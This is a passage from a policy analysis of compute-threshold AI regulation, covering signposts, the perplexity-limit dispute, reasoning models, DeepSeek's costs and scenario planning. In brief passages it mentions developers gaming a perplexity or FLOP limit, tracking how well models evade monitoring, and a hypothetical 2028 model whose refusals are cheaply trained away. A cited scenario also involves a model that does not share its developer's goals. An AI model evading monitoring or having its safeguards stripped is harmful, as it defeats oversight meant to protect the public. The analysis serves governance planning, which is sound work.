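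Nobody outside the companies can say how near the second trigger is. "Half of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the code. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies hold the most informative evidence, such as productivity figures and records of who or what wrote each piece of code. Researchers' own estimates are a poor substitute for that evidence. In one METR experiment with early 2025 tools, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

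### What developers no longer disclose

Leading developers once routinely published the size of their models and the compute used to train them. They now mostly keep these figures private, so outsiders have to estimate them. This matters a great deal to a government whose regulations depend on counting FLOP.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many far less. These included models that advanced the frontier.

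The compute-threshold rule would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. Shell's method would have led the government to watch for a leading model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or less, because one would probably appear before anyone could train a dangerous model within that limit. Someone has now trained such a leading model. This doesn't prove that the premise has failed, because a leading model may still be unable to shut down a power grid without expert help. The government would also want to know whether the figures include all the later stages of training and any larger model that helped to train the smaller one.

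The earlier ranking gave this premise a 60 percent chance of failing. If the government would expect to see such a model in 90 percent of the futures in which the premise fails and in 40 percent of the others, seeing one raises that chance to 77 percent. The chance of failure for the premise about modifying published models must then rise from 70 percent to at least 77 percent, because it is at least as likely to fail as this one.

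The same statement is mildly good news for the inspectors. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind Claude, fewer models may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP than Epoch AI projects, and the limit of 200 models may last longer.

Developers also have models that the public can't test. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the newest scores well above the best model the company has released. A signpost based on released models may therefore appear months late. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policies should respond to a model's capabilities as soon as it exists, rather than when it goes on sale, which means evaluators need access before release.

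Outsiders can still see many of the inputs. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as the most robust signals of AI progress, but add that compute alone does not guarantee capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a fuller source of information, in which AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between research, customers and safety work, and an independent auditor would check the reports.

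### Signposts for the compute-threshold rule

The table gives at least one signpost for each premise, in the order of the earlier ranking. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Premise, to December 2030 | Signpost | Baseline, December 2026 | Threshold | Source | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make a published model dangerous within the limit | Lag of the best downloadable models behind the best closed ones | About 4 months | 2 months | Epoch AI's index | AI testing agency |
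| Nobody can train a dangerous model from scratch within the limit | A leading model takes 10²⁶ FLOP or less | Already seen | One model | Developers' statements, then audits | Agency that enforces the rule |
| The same | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed capability | About 13-fold | 25-fold | Published prices and test scores | National statistics office |
| Nobody can distil a dangerous model within the limit | Share of the original's score that a distilled copy keeps | About 91% in mathematics, no public figure for attacks on grids | 90% on a grid test | Government experiments | AI testing agency |
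| No model below the threshold becomes dangerous with 1,000 times the usual inference compute | Share of capability gains from outside initial training | About half, for downloadable models | More than 75% | Ivanov's method, repeated yearly | AI testing agency |
| No more than 200 models exceed the threshold | Number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | About 30 expected by January 2027 | 100 | Developers' registrations | Head of inspections |
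| The same | Yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs | About fivefold | Below threefold | Audits, or outside estimates | Head of inspections |
| Nobody completes a run above the threshold in secret | AI chips that the government cannot locate | No public count | 64,000 H100s | Chipmakers' sales records, inspections of data centres | Export control office |
| Training stops before people use a model | Leading models that keep learning in use | No public count | One model | Developers' reports | Agency that enforces the rule |

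Each threshold should leave time for a response. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will nearly double every year, so a warning at 100 models gives the government about a year to recruit inspectors before there are 200. The two-month lag is based on the assumption that testers need about that long to examine a new closed model and warn grid operators before a downloadable equivalent appears.

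The threshold for growth in training compute is below its baseline because the limit of 200 models already fails on present trends. The government would learn nothing new from continued growth, but a slowdown would be a reason to think the limit might hold.

A developer needs roughly 64,000 chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two months. A shortfall that small would be difficult to find. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so the missing chips would be about 3 percent of one supplier's shipments in one quarter.

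Prices are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Epoch AI's September 2026 figure, a 13-fold fall per year, is for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even within one study, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. The government should therefore choose one test and one score and keep to them. These prices are also for running a model, so they are only indirect evidence of the cost of training one.

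The share of capability gains that comes from outside initial training is the nearest available measure of a change in paradigm. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared downloadable reasoning models that were equally good at predicting text after their initial training. Later models still scored higher on Epoch AI's capability index, and their scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. The uncertainty range is 35 to 75 percent, so measurement error alone could trigger a threshold set inside it.

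This signpost is also noisy because the gains come partly from reinforcement learning, which the rule counts, and partly from extra thinking during use, which it doesn't. All the models Ivanov studied still used large neural networks, so a rival approach would need its own signpost, such as a model of a different design entering the top ten on a capability index.

The speed of progress alone would not show which of these causes is responsible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes a way to estimate how much progress came from more training compute and how much from better software, but the calculation needs compute figures that developers now withhold.

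### How a limit can spoil a signpost

A signpost can stop being genuine once somebody gains from distorting it. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how this could happen to one of the best available measures of AI progress.

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call *pretraining loss* when they measure it after a model's initial training.

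Leading developers rarely published these figures until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he predicted further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on AI, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,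 2026).

The figures were immediately useful as a signpost because they showed an acceleration that a saturated benchmark could not have shown. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

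Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't capture what a model learns after its initial training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds Kaplan's comparison with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

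Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse while sacrificing almost nothing. If a developer made its model spread a tenth of its probability over random wrong words, the correct word's probability would fall by about a tenth. This would raise log-perplexity by about 0.105 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. At the pace since February, that would hide eight months of progress, and the developer could remove the noise after the measurement. An auditor who read the code would notice this trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe another obvious trick in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A very capable model that never uses the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it. They expect subtler versions to exist.

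Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Ivanov's estimate suggests how much progress they could still make that way. A cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the results for downloadable models also apply to the leading closed ones, though Ivanov doubts that this can be taken for granted.

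Even honestly reported perplexity figures are hard to compare. Models divide text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the perplexity per token of Anthropic's models and makes them look closer to a common limit than they are. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate.

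Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe, and they think auditors could examine the training data and try to bring out abilities a developer had hidden. But Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would do this, and it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a developer changes its training method for ordinary reasons.

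Kaplan would track other things alongside loss, including what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would make manipulation harder, because a developer that adds noise to its predictions would still have to explain why the finished model is so capable.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold encourages the same behaviour, since a developer can avoid supervision by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The government could guard against this with a secret grid test that triggers no legal duties, so that developers have little reason to prepare for it. If models just under the threshold began to do as well on the test as models far above it, the government would know that it could no longer use FLOP counts to decide which models to supervise.

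## How two technical assumptions were tested in 2024 and 2025

Between September 2024 and January 2025, two surprises tested premises that many AI scenarios relied on. OpenAI released a model whose answers improved when it reasoned for longer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models after a training run that it said cost under 6 million dollars. The dates and figures for both events are on record, so we can work out what a planner who had written down the right premises in mid-2024 would have seen, and when.

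### The arrival of reasoning models

A language model is first trained on a huge body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). They usually improved models by doing more pretraining.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a *reasoning model* that learns through reinforcement learning to work through a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent. When o1 produced 1,000 answers to each problem and a scoring program picked the best, the result rose to 93 percent. Accuracy improved steadily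 as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and as the model used more compute on each problem.

Two months later, Hu and Tong (2024) reported in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that leading laboratories had run into delays and disappointing results in trying to train a successor to GPT-4, according to three people with inside knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of ever-larger training runs, said that gains from the older approach, scaling up pretraining, had plateaued.

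OpenAI's next models fitted this account. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model. GPT-5, released six months later, outperformed it on many tasks with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training.

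### Which premise failed

The premise that progress comes from larger pretraining runs is easy to confuse with the premise that more compute produces more capability. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 seriously weakened the first premise but not the second.

A testable version of the first assumption would have been: "Through December 2025, each new leading model will take more pretraining compute than the one it replaces." A good signpost for its failure would have been a large jump in scores without a larger pretraining run. Scores jumped with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't disclose the size of the underlying model, so a sceptic could still suppose that it was bigger. In November, Hu and Tong reported that OpenAI had added another round of training to existing models like GPT-4.

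The first evidence that outsiders could examine closely came from DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model built on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek's V3, released a month earlier. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME math problems, compared with 39.2 percent for V3. The additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3 had needed.

Direct evidence about o1 came almost two years later. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison, in which GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A planner would have had a strong hint in September 2024, good evidence in January 2025 and confirmation in late 2026.

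It remained unclear whether pretraining had stopped working or still worked but had become less efficient than other methods. In support of the first view, Transformer, an AI news publication, noted that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The blogger tmychow argued for the second view in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and performed about as well as the earlier trend predicted, but researchers had found ways to get similar gains with less compute.

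The difference matters to a forecaster because, once developers had used up the cheaper methods, they would return to one that still worked. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that they would, because the compute used for reasoning could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year. Later evidence favours this view. Curves that Kaplan published in December 2026 show pretraining loss still falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's had been falling much faster since February.

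The premise that more compute produces more capability survived partly because it is vague. A developer can spend compute on pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments or longer answers, and a gain from any of them appears to confirm the premise. The returns can be very different, however. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, calculated from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Developers could make such increases at first because they started from a very low base. Ord expects most later gains from this approach to require longer reasoning, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

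A company that owned data centres could therefore have kept its plan to buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as its main model took a smaller training run. But a company that had designed all its data centres for enormous single training runs would have had to reconsider that design. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, told Hu and Tong that the industry would move from massive pretraining clusters towards networks of servers for running models.

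### What reasoning did to training thresholds

Reasoning models weakened the compute-threshold rule in two ways. First, they reduced the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If we apply the proportions in Epoch AI's illustration to a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, total training compute falls to about 2.2 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold. The rule counts reinforcement learning, but there was too little of it to offset the reduction in pretraining.

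The rule's other weakness is that it does not count compute used for inference. In February 2025, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warned that heavy use of compute after release could derail governance based on training thresholds. A revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says more cautiously that this could undermine such measures. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* found the same gap in the EU AI Act and in the US executive order that set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

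The more cautious wording now looks right. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models trained with different amounts of compute. To reach the same score on a test of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of reasoning, while those trained with 10²⁵ needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires roughly 25 times as much inference, although the token counts differ only 14-fold.

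At the 25-fold rate, 1,000 times the usual inference compute would be worth about 140 times as much training compute. This would seriously undermine the rule, because a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP could perform like one trained with more than 10²⁸. But the rate did not hold indefinitely. In every period Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores levelled off beyond a certain amount of reasoning, and models with more training compute did better at any given amount. However, the amount of reasoning at which scores level off has generally been increasing, so the premise still needs watching.

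Reasoning could also help a developer train the next model, because the developer can run an existing model for a long time and use its best answers as training data. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running one set of tests had fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, which suggests that such data is becoming very cheap to make. Outsiders cannot see how much developers rely on it.

California's legislature had some of this evidence when it considered and passed SB 53, since o1 was already out. The law's FLOP count still leaves out the compute used to run a finished model.

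### DeepSeek's 5.6-million-dollar training run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and published its weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, this comes to $5.576 million. On standard tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The report states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The cost table also has no separate line for the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to train V3.

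Such omissions can be large. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model with 32 billion parameters, criticises the habit of giving a single dollar figure and lists work that such a figure can leave out. At one stage, its developers tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This took nearly 37,000 chip-hours, at most a quarter of which went into the finished model.

The $5.576 million is nevertheless a plausible price for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size on the reported amount of data would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. The formulas do not explain why V3 was so good for its cost. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed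 no better than V3. It attributes the difference to DeepSeek's improved algorithms, including a design that uses only part of the network for each token.

Investors paid little attention until R1 came out in January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) records this as the largest one-day loss of market value by any company. Shares in suppliers and power companies also fell. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that day that DeepSeek had developed its model for under $6 million, about 3 to 5 percent of the reported cost of developing OpenAI's o1.

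The 6 million dollars, rounded up from about 5.6 million, was the price of V3's final training run, but it was compared with a figure for o1 that was described as a development cost. The model that matched o1 was also R1, not V3. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the additional training for R1 at 294,000 dollars, which brings the total for both models to about 5.9 million, excluding the research behind them.

### Matching a model and surpassing it

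DeepSeek's R1 showed that matching an existing AI capability could be cheap, but not that reaching a new one could be. OpenAI had announced its o1 model four months before R1. The two models did almost equally well on the AIME, but R1 scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent against 75.7) and far lower on a test of factual knowledge (30.1 against 47.0). Users of one public ranking site placed R1 joint first with o1 and a Google model, a remarkable result for a model that anyone could download.

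Reaching a new capability first usually costs more than matching it later, because the leader has to pay for the experiments that fail. A company that follows already knows that the goal is possible and roughly how others reached it. Epoch AI's $9 billion estimate for OpenAI's research and training compute in 2025 is therefore a better guide to the cost of leading than the price of any single run, but it overstates the cost of any one advance because it covers everything OpenAI was working on.

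A planner in mid-2024 could have separated the two with these premises:

- Through December 2025, matching the best model of a year earlier will take a final training run that costs more than 50 million dollars.
- Through December 2025, no organisation that spends less than a billion dollars a year on compute will release a model clearly better than all existing ones.

V3 disproved the first premise in December 2024, a month before the stock market reacted. DeepSeek published the number of chip-hours it had used, and anyone could test the model. Neither V3 nor R1 disproved the second premise. Outsiders still could not check the training cost directly, and they did not know how much DeepSeek had spent on research.

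Only the first premise matters for the compute-threshold rule. Training V3 took about a thirty-fourth of the rule's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If GPT-4o had been able to shut down a power grid, DeepSeek could have given V3 the same ability seven months later without coming near the threshold.

The episode was harder to interpret for a government that restricted exports of advanced chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that such controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the frontier. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the company's problem was bans on chips, not a shortage of money. The controls had evidently slowed DeepSeek without stopping it, so a planner would have needed to know whether the policy was meant to slow development or stop it.

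### What investment did next

Companies kept building data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than 210 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend 720 to 740 billion dollars for the full year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts this at nearly three times the level two years earlier.

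Rising investment counts against the belief that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but it doesn't show that training had stayed expensive. Cheaper models can attract more users, who need more chips, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer. Nvidia made a similar point on the day its shares fell, when it praised DeepSeek's work as an example of scaling at the time of use. Rising investment is therefore a poor signpost for the cost premise, because a planner would expect it whether or not training became cheap.

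The spending also doesn't prove that the investors who sold in January 2025 were wrong about everything. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70 percent in a year to about 62 billion dollars. If their customers don't eventually pay enough to cover the buildings and chips, some of those investors' doubts will look better founded.

### Grading published scenarios

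Few scenario writers have compared their technical predictions with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is an exception. Overall, the group found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027. Some of the results on compute and money were:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Mostly on pace |
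| Growth in the largest training run | Possibly behind, with no run thought to be much larger than GPT-4.5 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue of 18 billion dollars | About 20 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company valued at 500 billion dollars in June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Top American companies 0 to 2 months apart |

The prediction about training runs may have been wrong, which would be consistent with the shift to reasoning models, although the group stresses that it is extremely uncertain about the size of the runs. The narrower lead suggests that AI 2027 overestimated how hard it is to catch up, at least for companies that can already afford large data centres.

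The overall grade depends on how the group weighted its 15 individual predictions, seven of which concerned compute. When the group weighted all 15 equally, the average rose to 75 percent and the median to 84. It preferred the lower figure because it considers compute less central to the pace of AI progress. Most of its uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. A reader who knew only that the compute forecast was accurate would therefore be too confident in the rest of the scenario.

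The group graded its own predictions, although it published them with its verdicts in a spreadsheet. AI 2027 also appeared in April 2025, after both o1 and R1, so its record can't show whether forecasters anticipated either model.

An earlier scenario, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, provides a better test of that. It predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that open models would fade, which depended on rivals being unable to match the leaders cheaply. V3 and R1 were early evidence against that assumption. The scorecard is one person's grading, offered for others to criticise.

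### How hindsight sharpens a signpost

In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) interpreted the late-2024 reports of disappointing training runs as mounting evidence that explosive growth in AI "may be coming to an end". That was a reasonable interpretation, but the reports alone could not show whether AI was about to stall or developers were about to change their methods, because a planner would have expected the same reports in either case. R1 and GPT-5 have since made those reports look like the first signs of a new paradigm.

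The verdict also depends on when the planner makes it. In August 2025, just after GPT-5's release, a planner might have concluded that large pretraining runs were over. By the end of 2026, that conclusion looks premature because pretraining loss is falling quickly again.

Choosing these two episodes adds to the distortion, since both are famous because they turned out to matter. A fair test of signposts would include false alarms, but few people keep a record of those. The Situational Awareness scorecard lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict, which is a useful safeguard. A government that has set its percentages in advance could also record, on the day its planners see each signpost, what they think it means.

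## Describing the world in which an assumption has failed

Signposts can show the government that a premise of the compute-threshold rule is failing, but to prepare for the failure, planners have to imagine living through it. Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend that planners write a "world", a short scenario in which the assumption has failed, before choosing any hedging actions.

They use a picnic to explain the reason. If people could stop the rain, they would need to know only that rain spoils picnics. To prepare for rain, people have to picture it starting to fall, and then they notice what they should do beforehand, such as clearing a space indoors for the table, deciding who will carry what, and moving the barbecue under the eaves.

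Describing a world in which the assumption has failed is optional. A few leaders could discuss the broken assumption and go straight to a list of actions. Dewar and colleagues prefer to describe the world first, though they admit that this preference rests more on experience than on logic. They have found that a vivid situation makes people more productive and draws in those with different points of view. Working out how the present could turn into that world also tends to suggest new signposts.

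### Treating the failure as certain

Planners describe the world as though the assumption had already failed, even if they think failure unlikely. They need the probability of failure earlier, when they rank the assumptions, and later, when they decide how much to spend, but it would distract them while they write. For example, officials who discuss a 60 percent chance that somebody can train a dangerous model below the threshold may spend the meeting debating whether 60 is the right number. If they accept that the model exists, they have to make practical decisions, such as who will call the power companies.

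RAND took outlines of four worlds to a three-day Army workshop for Army 21. In one of them, the United States no longer keeps order around the world because of budget pressure, weaker industry, a stronger United Nations and lobbying by multinational companies. The UN still calls on American ships and aircraft but uses regional armies on land, which leaves the US Army with little to do abroad.

The participants redesigned the Army for this world. They gave it a combat force of only three to five divisions, a large body of reservists for training and assistance at home, and an active-duty branch to train the reserves and the National Guard. They concluded that this world was better than the present one. Officers would probably not have reached that conclusion if they had only been told that America had stopped being the world's policeman.

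The description of a world needs only enough detail to make the failure vivid to the people who must respond. Dewar and colleagues imagine a world in which the Army's long-range weapons no longer work. Engineers who have to restore the weapons need to know which enemy systems defeated them. Officers who write doctrine need to know what the Army can no longer do in battle, but can skip most of that technical detail. For the compute-threshold rule, the government needs to know how many chips a dangerous model takes, what it costs and who has it, but not how the new training method works.

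### A dangerous model for four million dollars

The premise with the clearest consequences for the rule is that nobody can train a dangerous model from scratch with 10²⁶ FLOP or less. A world in which it has failed might read as follows:

> It is December 2028. Training a model that can shut down a regional power grid without expert help takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold. Two years ago it took a hundred times as much, but training methods have become about ten times as efficient each year. Anyone who can rent 1,300 H100 chips for two months can do it for just under 4 million dollars. Three companies and a university have trained such models unintentionally while building assistants for engineers. In September the university published its model, which refused to help with attacks. In October somebody trained the refusals away for less than 40,000 dollars and posted the result,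 which thousands of people have downloaded. None of the four developers registered its model with the government, because the rule did not require it.

The figures are illustrative. The fall in compute follows Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, and the price uses the rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. The estimate for removing the refusals is based on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reports that adapting a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in its initial training.

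In this world, about 100 models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, if Epoch AI's projection holds, and inspectors know who developed them. Officials can still find the largest data centres and can download the altered model like anyone else, but they cannot see training runs on 1,300 chips. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could support more than 15,000 such runs at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes more generally that, as training becomes more efficient, governments have to monitor more of the world's compute to detect the same capability.

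The plan's threshold no longer works because it directs all 40 inspectors to models other than the four that caused the problem. The inspectors' skills and their contacts at the large companies are still useful, since those companies may know how to defend against the model. Withdrawing the model is no longer possible because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

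In this world, the other premises still hold as far as possible. Nobody is hiding enormous training runs, for example, and the inspectors are not overwhelmed. Planners can then trace each action they think of to the premise whose failure prompted it.

### Sixty-three combinations

Premises can also fail together, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If a plan can fail in *M* ways, there are 2ᴹ possible futures, because each failure either happens or doesn't, and 2ᴹ − 1 of them include at least one failure. The six premises first listed for the compute-threshold rule, with one way of failing each, give 63 combinations. Adding the seventh, that training stops before people use a model, brings the total to 127.

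The premise about training from scratch can fail only if the one about published models also fails. This rules out 32 of the 127 combinations of failed premises, but the remaining 95 are still far too many to write up.

RAND treats each failure separately, which reduces the number of worlds from 2ᴹ − 1 to *M*. Dewar and colleagues accept that some failures may be worse in combination, but they think the benefit of exploring this in advance doesn't justify the effort of trying to cover every case. If *M* is still too large, they suggest starting with the worlds that take the least work relative to the risk they address and leaving the rest for a later round of planning.

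They cite experience in business planning, where more than six worlds become unwieldy and fewer than three suggest a lack of imagination. This is a rule of thumb, and they allow as few as two worlds when planners need a rigorous justification for each, or a dozen when the aim is to show how uncertain the future is. For the compute-threshold rule, the government can stay within the usual range by covering its seven premises with six worlds, because the world of December 2028 already includes a published model that somebody has made dangerous.

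Other scenario writers combine uncertainties from the start. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, produced for the British government, uses six critical uncertainties. Even two outcomes for each would give 64 possible futures, so GO-Science used research and expert judgement to choose five that were coherent and different from one another. Combining uncertainties allows for developments that tend to occur together, which RAND's approach ignores. But if a policy does badly in one of the five futures, it is harder to tell which of the six uncertainties was responsible.

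Changing even two premises at once makes it harder to isolate the effect of either. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells AI 2027 with two main differences. The leading American company now has two rivals only a month behind it, and the other change concerns an ending in which that company shuts down a model found not to share its goals. A reader who wants to know only what closer competition does would have to separate its effect from that of the other change.

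### When premises share a cause

Considering failures one at a time is safe if they are independent, because several are then unlikely to happen together. Suppose three premises each have a 20 percent chance of failing by 2030. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three premises fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

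Suppose that a single event with a 15 percent probability would break all three premises. Each premise still has a 20 percent chance of failing if other causes break it in about 5.9 percent of the futures without the event, because 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 ≈ 0.20. The chance that all three fail is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³, or about 15 percent. The chance that at least one fails drops to 1 − 0.85 × 0.941³, or about 29 percent.

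| Premises that fail | If independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 70.9% |
| Exactly one | 38.4% | 13.3% |
| Exactly two | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 15.0% |

A planner who looks at the premises one at a time can't tell these two cases apart, since each premise has the same 20 percent chance of failing in both. But with a shared cause, the plan is more likely to survive intact, and all three premises break in about half of the futures in which anything goes wrong, compared with fewer than one in 60 if they are independent. A planner who describes only three worlds, each with one failed premise, would then leave out the most likely kind of failure, in which all three break together.

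The failures of technical premises about AI often share causes. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and marks which of them could cause or worsen others. Failing to restrict AI research could directly cause three of the others: better methods of distributed training, further gains in efficiency, and new paradigms or greater use of inference. These developments threaten the compute-threshold rule's premises about secret training runs, cheap training and inference, respectively. The rule does not restrict research, and if AI systems began to automate it, all three developments could speed up together.

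A shared cause can also make one premise more likely to fail and another less likely. If developers turned to smaller models, more of the dangerous ones might fall below the threshold, but fewer models would exceed it, so the count would be more likely to stay within the limit of 200. The two premises are then less likely to fail together than if they were independent.

Dewar and colleagues would reply that the method already allows for this. They accept a joint world when planners can clearly show that a particular combination needs special attention, as long as such worlds remain the exception. RAND also recognized shared causes, and used the break-up of the Soviet Union as an example of one event that would weaken several assumptions.

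The reply is a sound reason to limit work, but for AI the exception will come up often enough that planners should look for it. A joint world, in which several premises fail together, is worth writing if planners can name one plausible event that would break those premises, and if the response to one failure depends on another premise that the same event would break. Separate worlds are enough when the premises merely fail at the same time and the response to each failure would still work.

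Low-compute training and distributed training meet both conditions. If training needs much less compute but each run stays in one place, the government can look for smaller clusters of chips. If developers can split a run among many sites but still need 10²⁶ FLOP, the government can look for the heavy data traffic between the sites, which Barnett suggests internet providers could help to detect. If both happen, somebody could divide 1,300 chips among ten ordinary server rooms, and both searches would probably fail.

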